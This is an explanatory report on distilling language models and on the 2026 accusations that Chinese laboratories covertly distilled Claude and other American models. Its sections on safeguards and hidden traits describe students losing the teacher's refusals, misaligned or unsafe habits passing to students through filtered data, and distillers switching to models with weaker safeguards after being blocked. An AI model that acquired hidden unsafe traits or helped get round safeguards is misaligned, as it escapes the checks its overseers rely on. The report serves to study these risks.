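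A thousand solutions can show a student how to work, by writing at length, checking intermediate results and going back when something fails, but they can't contain the mathematics needed for a thousand other problems. On this reading, the student learns a habit from the teacher, while its ability comes from pretraining, which in these cases was paid for by Alibaba, the publisher of Qwen. *LIMO* goes further and suggests that a few samples could activate any reasoning ability, however complex, if its two conditions hold. That claim extrapolates from mathematics, a subject on which pretraining data is unusually rich. OpenThoughts 3 used 1.2 million examples on a much smaller student, and small students may have less ability to bring out.

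### When the teacher is too strong

More capable models do not always make better teachers, as OpenThoughts 3 also found. One proposed reason is the capacity gap between teacher and student. A small network may be unable to reproduce the outputs of a far more capable model, and may do better with a weaker teacher whose outputs it can reproduce.

*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect under controlled conditions. The researchers pretrained students of 0.4 billion parameters to match the probabilities of teachers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion. They measured the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions (lower is better). Without a teacher, the student scored 0.896. With teachers of 1.3 and 2.0 billion parameters it reached 0.871, and with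 the largest teacher 0.873. The reversal is tiny, and the researchers do not call it statistically significant. More importantly, a much better teacher brought no further gain.

They then altered the student so that its final internal state for each token feeds into its processing of the next. This added about 3% to the parameter count. The altered student went from 0.860 with the smallest teacher to 0.851 with the largest, and did not get worse again. So at least some of the gap comes from how the student computes, and a developer can reduce it without changing the teacher.

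The evidence on reasoning traces is weaker than it once appeared. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) noted that earlier studies had compared students with one another only after distillation. They reran one of these studies and added each student's score before distillation, using Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics tests. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier work had largely been comparing how much it harmed different students.

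Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The students may have forgotten some of what they knew, or the teacher's text may have been poorer than the data Alibaba had already used to tune them. s1 succeeded by training a student from the same family on 1,000 carefully chosen hard questions, so the choice of examples probably matters a great deal. The earlier study also kept only the questions that both the weak and the strong teacher could solve, which removed the hard examples that only a strong teacher can provide.

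The researchers therefore ran a fairer test. They took 15 puzzle-like tasks on which the teachers were more than 30 points ahead of the students on average, and used every correct answer from each teacher. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed signs of a capacity gap, with the smallest students learning more from the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in reasoning length, only 2 of 10 tasks showed signs of a gap. Where one teacher was clearly much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

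Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap "does not consistently dominate". That is fair, although 8 out of 11 is a majority, and most of the results come from single training runs on small test sets. They also found that stronger teachers helped mainly by getting more answers right, which supplied more examples, and less by reasoning better.

These experiments are better evidence about making small, cheap models than about competition between laboratories. A rival's student may have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the capacity gap should then be much smaller. In that respect, the scores of R1's students probably understate how much of a teacher's ability a large laboratory's student could retain.

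A large student still inherits the teacher's blind spots. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this mathematically. Write s for the student's output, t for the teacher's and t₀ for the correct one, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

In their model, simple networks learn a rule that includes a factor the teacher cannot represent. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the true error without changing the course of training or the imitation error. A developer who tracks only how closely the student matches the teacher would therefore see nothing wrong. If the student is too small, by contrast, the imitation error stays high.

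### Narrow skills and broad ones

Distillers choose the prompts, and students improve most on tasks like those in the prompts. The fine-tuned agent model described earlier, for example, nearly matched its teachers on the chosen tasks but did worse on others. So a student can equal its teacher on a well-known test and still be much weaker in general.

Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this. Its example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled from the full-sized ones. The mini models are often worse at recalling facts, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Human preference also misled researchers in 2023, so this close result is weak evidence that the smaller model has kept the full range of abilities. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could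 keep that full range.

Opinions differ on how much distillation helps with long agentic tasks. Epoch AI, following Nathan Lambert, argues that a model needs large-scale RL of its own to reason well in many different environments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation brought significant gains in agentic work, programming and logical reasoning in the company's own experiments, with fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. Anthropic gives no scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The two views are compatible if distillation gives a model a good start on such tasks and RL provides the remaining improvement.

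On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on unauthorised distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the office told them that models made this way do not fully replicate the originals, but let foreign companies release products that perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost.

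Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He accepted that this had been true a few months earlier but argued that it no longer always was. His example was GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which critics accuse of distilling Claude Opus 4.6. In his tests, GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 across ten hacking scenarios built around real vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on them.

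The previous generation had behaved much as the memorandum describes. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored well on public benchmarks but did very badly on Lebovic's scenarios. Its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, regularly beat Opus 4.6 on those scenarios.

Lebovic's result refutes the claim that such models are good only at public benchmarks. It doesn't show that GLM 5.1 matches Opus 4.6 overall, and Lebovic says his scenarios don't cover a model's full range of abilities. He also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest American models at the time, outperformed GLM 5.1. If Opus 4.6 declined any step of an attack, its score would understate its skill. The most important limitation is that the test doesn't measure how much of GLM 5.1's ability, if any, came from Claude rather than from Zhipu's own training.

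### Refusals and other safeguards

Students sometimes pick up a teacher's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT text, because the models learned to decline questionable requests the way ChatGPT did. But the student in OpenThoughts 3 lost much of its caution. A distiller who wants skill in mathematics and programming will ask the teacher about those subjects, and the answers will rarely include a refusal.

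Other safeguards never appear in the text a student trains on. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it bans accounts that misuse its models. A student trained on Claude's replies gets neither. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it was saying that the safeguards do not transfer. The later claim is right about classifiers and account bans, but the earlier one fits the evidence on refusals better.

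A distiller can also add safeguards. When DeepSeek trained R1, it built a safety reward model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) criticizes companies for having "in practice" released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. This criticism is about the companies' choices, and could also apply to a model trained without distillation.

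The student may also call itself ChatGPT or Claude if its training text includes replies in which the teacher does so and the developer doesn't filter them out. Using the teacher's name is poor evidence of deliberate distillation, since the Berkeley group gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations from public sources, and any developer that pretrains on web pages will take in some of the same material.

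### Hidden traits

Filtering a teacher's outputs does not always keep its traits from reaching the student. In 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write apparently unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered the text to remove any sign of the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy still acquired the trait. VentureBeat reports that the same thing happened when the training data was code or reasoning traces, and when the trait was dangerous misalignment instead of a harmless preference.

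The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared model and θ₀ + d those of the teacher, where d is the small change that produced the trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. A student that starts at θ₀ and learns to reduce the squared difference takes its first step in the direction JᵀJd. Comparing that direction with the teacher's own change gives

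d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step can never point away from d, whatever the prompts are about, so learning to write the teacher's numbers also tends to move the student towards the teacher's trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its sensitivities are different.

Unsafe habits can spread this way among agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen students on filtered data from teachers with such habits. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agents worked over several turns and their tool calls ran, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control group. The results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem because general ability barely changed. The student scored 65.7%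 on a broad knowledge test, against 68.4% for the baseline, and did slightly better than the baseline at school arithmetic. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends testing students for unsafe behaviour even when the training data looks harmless, especially if teacher and student share a base architecture.

A Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model on Claude's text does not meet the shared-model condition. Subliminal learning is more of a concern for companies that distil their own models, and for people who fine-tune an open-weight model on text from a related model.

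### Dangerous abilities

Dangerous abilities may spread more easily than hidden traits. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the text collected from the model barely mentions them. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. If that is right, a provider cannot keep such abilities out of a student just by having its model refuse to discuss them.

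The claim fits the s1 and *LIMO* results. A base model pretrained on a lot of biology might well use that knowledge better after mathematical examples have trained it to reason at length. The 2023 experiments found no such spillover, but their base models had much less knowledge to draw on. R1's smallest student suggests a limit, since it solved most of the MATH problems but scored not far above guessing on graduate-level science.

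Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking challenges from public lists of vulnerabilities and collected another American laboratory's solutions to them. This suggests that general distillation had not already given Zhipu's model enough hacking skill, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to collect the solutions.

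## What have laboratories been accused of, and how strong is the evidence?

Since January 2025, American laboratories, and later the US government, have accused Chinese companies, including Zhipu, of distilling American models without permission. There is fairly strong evidence that several of these companies used Claude covertly and on a very large scale, although almost none of it is public. The evidence about what they gained is much weaker, and the US government's most detailed document on the subject contains dates that cannot all be right.

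### The accusations in order

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of bypassing its API restrictions to obtain reasoning traces that OpenAI hid from customers. OpenAI told reporters it had some evidence but did not publish it. A year later, this was still the best-known case, according to Interconnects.

Three American companies made accusations in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Just Security also reports that Google's threat intelligence group had documented similar attempts on Gemini.

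Anthropic gave far more detail. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about programming with agents, and 3.4 million to Moonshot, covering agents, programming, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000. In some, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and in others it asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept.

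The White House formally made the accusation in an April memorandum, mainly against entities in China. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, about a new campaign. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* quotes Anthropic as blaming operators "affiliated with Alibaba" and its AI laboratory, Qwen.

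In July, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company on X of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist". CyberScoop reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

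Two longer documents followed in September. On the 8th, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI), and lists American models that each allegedly distilled. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew about it. They do not allege that the government directed it, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

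In its threat report of the same month, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories. Five of them are also in the advisory, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic leaves out StepFun, which is in the advisory.

All the counts in the table come from Anthropic. The daily averages are simple division.

| Published | Company accused | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
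|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
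| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods overlap and differ in length, so adding these numbers up or ranking the companies by them would be misleading. For example, DeepSeek's total for September is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no counts in September for MiniMax or SenseTime.

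The two figures for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June and are hard to reconcile. If the figure in the June letter included everything Alibaba had sent by 5 June, then at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come in the following eight weeks. That is more than 2 million a day, over three times the earlier rate. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Traffic may have grown that much, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or Anthropic may have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

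### How the companies allegedly got access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Any use of Claude by these laboratories therefore broke Anthropic's rules, even if they never trained on its answers.

Most of the traffic allegedly went through resellers, which open accounts in bulk under false identities and sell access to them. Some pay with stolen cards or use API credentials stolen from legitimate customers. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies also reached American models through cloud platforms and services that pass requests to many models, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

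A laboratory can also get Claude's answers without sending any requests. Some intermediaries keep the conversations that pass through them and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling business through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect users' conversations for training. The inference is reasonable but unproven, since a company that only wanted to make money from reselling would probably have had little reason to leave out its own models.

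Moonshot and DeepSeek have been accused of giving their own customers Claude's answers without telling them. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. It allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users who reached its models through programming tools. Both companies are said to have kept exchanges for training.

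This would be serious for the customers, who had no way of knowing where their data went. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests sent to DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database. These users presumably did not intend to share this data with an American company.

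Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of something milder. It says Xiaomi saved users' conversations with its MiMo models and later sent the same requests to Claude to produce training data, but it found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to customers. Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one model to gather these conversations, because most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. But the timing would look the same if Xiaomi had offered the trial for ordinary commercial reasons and only then noticed how useful the conversations were.

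### What a provider can see

Anthropic has a record of each request to Claude, including the text, the account that sent it, the time, the network address and how the customer paid. In February it said it had attributed all three campaigns with high confidence by comparing network addresses, other request metadata and the infrastructure involved. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

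Some of this evidence would be hard to explain away. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Thousands of truly separate customers would be unlikely to switch together, even though ordinary customers also switch to new models.

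Attribution is less certain when the traffic comes through a shared reseller. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it associates with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It evidently separated some of this traffic, but it does not say how much it could not separate, or whether it counted any exchanges in two companies' totals. "Affiliated with Alibaba" is also a looser description than "Alibaba", and could cover a small team acting without the company's approval. Interconnects said DeepSeek's use of Claude in February was probably the work of a small team that much of the company's training staff didn't know about. It is hard to believe the same of the Alibaba case, which involved 151 million exchanges over three months.

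Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic's September report also covers a dating-app scam, for which it lists web domains, a network address and the names of the apps. It publishes no comparable identifiers for the distillation campaigns. There are sensible reasons to withhold them, since publishing them could help distillers avoid detection and expose customers whose credentials had been stolen. But without them, the public case relies on the word of a company that competes with the accused.

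The advisory is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the agencies do not reveal their sources and American laboratories had been sending complaints to the government for months. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, and they name models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. But if they relied largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI told them, their agreement with those companies adds little evidence.

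Even so, Chinese laboratories probably did use Claude covertly and heavily. Anthropic names the companies and gives details, including dates and account numbers, and it would risk a lot by inventing them. But even if Moonshot, for example, forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, that may not have improved Kimi much.

### What an exchange count leaves out

An exchange is a request and its reply. It isn't necessarily a training example, and some of the exchanges probably contributed nothing to training. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests to try to obtain hidden reasoning. Most of those requests failed, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its totals include failures like these.

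Other exchanges were ordinary work rather than distillation. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build internal software and study model designs, and the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. This broke Anthropic's rules and may have saved both companies a lot of effort.

The figures for Zhipu show that the number of exchanges can be much higher than the number of training examples they produce. Anthropic attributed to the company more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, most of them used to clean up text that Zhipu already had. It separately counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through the system for cleaning reasoning traces. A laboratory that asks for an answer, sends it back for cleaning and then has Claude judge the result has used three exchanges to produce at most one example.

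In Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimated from the February figures that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a dataset ten times that size would be very reasonable. So Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained enough text to improve their models meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model.

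The same assumption applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the size of the Olmo dataset. Alibaba may have found a use for that much text, perhaps in midtraining, but it seems more likely that the average exchange was shorter than Lambert assumed, or that much of the traffic was for cleaning, grading and programming. Long agent sessions also resend earlier text with each new request, so their token counts can be many times the amount of new text.

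The counts may also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the use of Claude that its investigators recognise. Its totals leave out all use of other companies' models, and any conversations that a laboratory bought from a third party and Anthropic has not traced. Lambert also raised this problem in February, and the discovery of MiniMax's shell company suggests he was right to raise it.

Linking the exchanges to a finished model is harder still. Anthropic says Alibaba used transcripts from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Lebovic had tested Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus by 24 April, so the exchanges counted from May to July, whose number drew attention to the case, could not have helped train either model. Earlier exchanges might have, and Anthropic's investigation goes back to February.

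The best evidence that a laboratory trained on Claude's text would be its training data or the code that processed it. Anthropic seems to have evidence nearly that strong about SenseTime, which it says used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, the text more than likely went into a model. Measuring how much the text improved that model would require comparing it with the same model trained without the text, which nobody outside SenseTime could do.

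### The dates in the advisory

The agencies make their most specific claims about DeepSeek. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve models came out afterwards:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
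| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the old names, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 that August. If the agencies meant the whole series, DeepSeek could have distilled most of the models on the list. The stated period is still wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They say it used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. Again, they could mean a later version.

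These may just be drafting errors, since someone could have merged several lists under one date range. But they matter for the original R1, the model that alarmed investors and prompted OpenAI's first accusation. Of the teachers on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative existed in time to train it, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, whose hidden traces were the subject of that accusation, is not on the list. The advisory therefore does not support the claim that DeepSeek built R1 from the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

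The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of the model whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

GPT-oss-20b, one of the models Moonshot is supposed to have used, does not belong in a list of unauthorised distillation, because it is an open-weight model whose permissive licence lets anyone train on its outputs.

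### Did Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, the same claim Kratsios made in July. Nathan Lambert thinks the timeline rules it out. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the same point sarcastically on X, writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

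Fable had been available before July. The personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* (ignacyr) gives the time gap in Moonshot's argument as 37 days, which would put Fable's release around 9 June. eWeek's account implies that access was restricted on 12 June. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Fable after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. If these dates are right, Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers for about three days in June and again for two weeks in July.

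Five weeks is far too short to build K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from scratch, so Moonshot must have pretrained it before Fable came out. Kratsios had not claimed that Fable's outputs supplied the whole model. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's text at a late stage, or used Fable to check or grade its own data. Fine-tuning can be quick. The OpenThoughts project, for example, trained a much smaller model on 1.2 million examples in about two days.

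A large contribution from Fable is harder to fit into the timeline. Moonshot trained nine specialist models for K3 and then combined them. Fine-tuning normally comes before this stage, so Fable's text would have had to arrive early enough to leave time for the later work. Training on it would also have had to work well on the first attempt, but open projects often have trouble when they switch to a new teacher model.

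Anthropic's report casts further doubt on the claim. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class (Mythos is the more restricted of the two), and the case it describes is Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards got in the way, so it switched to models with weaker ones. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges with its models over the months in which K3 appeared, but the vast majority of requests in the forwarded traffic it describes went to Opus. If Moonshot had extracted a significant amount from Fable directly, Anthropic should have been the first to know. But it could have missed transcripts that Moonshot bought elsewhere, and the report does not cover every case Anthropic has found.

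Some users have instead given several models the same prompts and found that K3's answers resembled Claude's, according to ignacyr. This resemblance cannot identify Fable as the teacher, because the Claude models also resemble one another and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling older ones. The LessWrong essay *On Kimi K3* nevertheless concludes that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3 but comes nowhere near explaining all of it. The evidence for distillation from Claude is much stronger than the evidence that Fable was the main source. Lawfare reports that even Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubts that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation".

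The dates do not quite rule out the agencies' claim, but they make it improbable that Fable played a large role. Xian's reply, however, does not address the accusations about Opus and earlier models.

### The replies

DeepSeek has given the fullest answer, though only about R1. In the peer-reviewed R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, the company says it trained the underlying base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

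The reviewers could judge whether the method was plausible, but they had no practical way to inspect all of the model's training data. The method does make DeepSeek's account credible, because R1-Zero improved through reinforcement learning without worked examples, and other researchers have since used similar methods on their own models. DeepSeek has published considerably more evidence about the original R1 than OpenAI has. None of this evidence applies to Anthropic's later accusations, which concern a different teacher model and exchanges after the paper appeared.

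None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and Xian was posting as an employee, not speaking for the company. The companies' silence isn't evidence either way, since a company might keep quiet because the charge is true or because any detailed denial would invite questions about its training data.

The Chinese government has said more. In July the Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Moonshot but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, highlights this combination. The two positions are consistent if the ministry means that Chinese companies distil models but have not distilled American ones, though it is hard to see how it could know this about every Chinese laboratory.

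On 9 September, the ministry gave a similar answer to the advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that it called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of politicising "a normal technical and commercial issue". The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and threatened to retaliate against measures that used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's AI to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Neither ministry appears to have addressed the specific accounts, dates or customers that Anthropic described.

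The charge of double standards has some force. American companies distil one another's models too, as Musk admitted under oath about xAI. Critics outside government also point to the material the American laboratories trained their own models on. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with that history is poorly placed to argue that learning from other people's text without permission is theft.

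That doesn't make the accusations false, or the two practices alike in every respect. Anthropic defines illicit distillation partly by its secrecy and the false accounts that make it possible. Customers whose credentials a reseller has stolen have a complaint regardless of how Anthropic obtained its books. So do Moonshot's customers, if the company really did send their requests to Claude.

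## How much does distillation save, and does it explain how close rivals are?

Training text from a rival's model costs very little by AI industry standards. It can replace examples that human experts would otherwise write, and it may reduce the developer's compute needs several-fold. The developer still has to pay for pretraining, experiments and reinforcement learning (RL). Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, and specialists disagree about whether distillation is the main reason the gap was so small. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

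### What the text costs

Lambert's estimate that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table prices this and some other quantities at $25 per million tokens, roughly what a leading laboratory might charge for its best model's output. The size of R1's dataset comes from Epoch AI, which estimates about 5,000 tokens for each of the dataset's 800,000 examples.

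| Text | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset the size of R1's | 4 billion | $100,000 |
| A dataset the size of Olmo 3's | 20 billion | $500,000 |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, as counted in February | 150–400 billion | $3.75–10 million |
| Alibaba's exchanges from May to July, on the same assumption | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $38–95 million |

The last row is probably much too high, because Alibaba's exchanges were probably shorter than Lambert assumed. The real bills may have been lower in every case, because providers usually charge less for text a customer sends than for text the model writes, and shared subscriptions and cut-price resellers reduce the cost further. However, much of the money is spent on processing existing data, which according to Interconnects takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

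Training on the text also takes little compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as R1 does, on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, about 45 times as much.

Distillation saves money because the distiller would otherwise have to pay people to write worked examples. American labs get many of their examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts in subjects like medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge says these companies earn billions of dollars this way, and calls the practice distilling from humans. At the price in the table, a 5,000-token solution from a model costs 12.5 cents, so 800,000 solutions would cost $100,000. If an expert charged $50 per solution, which is only a guess, the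 same number would cost $40 million.

Chinese laboratories may save more from distillation than others, because they have fewer good alternatives to it. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects), visited most of the leading ones in 2026. He found no Chinese equivalent of the data vendors Scale or Mercor, and one team told him it had tried local vendors and found their work poor.

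A laboratory can also generate examples by running an open-weight model itself, but that requires hardware. The Olmo 3 team used millions of hours of chip time to do this. It could not have afforded the chips, so it relied mostly on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. An API customer pays only for what it uses, which Lambert considers far less risky than committing to a large cluster.

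### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model is the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3, the model it built R1 on. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and fine-tuning and RL together took only 5,000.

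The figure is plausible for the final training run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule for training compute gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the estimate in Epoch AI's database.

About 96% of the money therefore went on pretraining, which training on a rival's answers does not replace. The stages in which developers normally use text from a teacher model cost DeepSeek about $10,000 in chip time, so skipping them would have saved 0.2% of the total.

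The figure leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, as well as earlier research. If DeepSeek used distilled data, as the American security agencies allege, a dataset the size of R1's would have added about 2% to it at the price in the table. The omitted research matters far more to the cost of building V3.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and staff

According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI laboratories buy goes into experiments, because developers have to find out which methods still work in larger models. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If distillation could replace most of this research, their accounts ought to show less spending on experiments.

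Distillation also adds experiments, because a laboratory must work out how to combine a new teacher model's answers with the rest of its data. Interconnects calls this "fundamentally a research problem" and suggests that Chinese laboratories may have become especially good at it.

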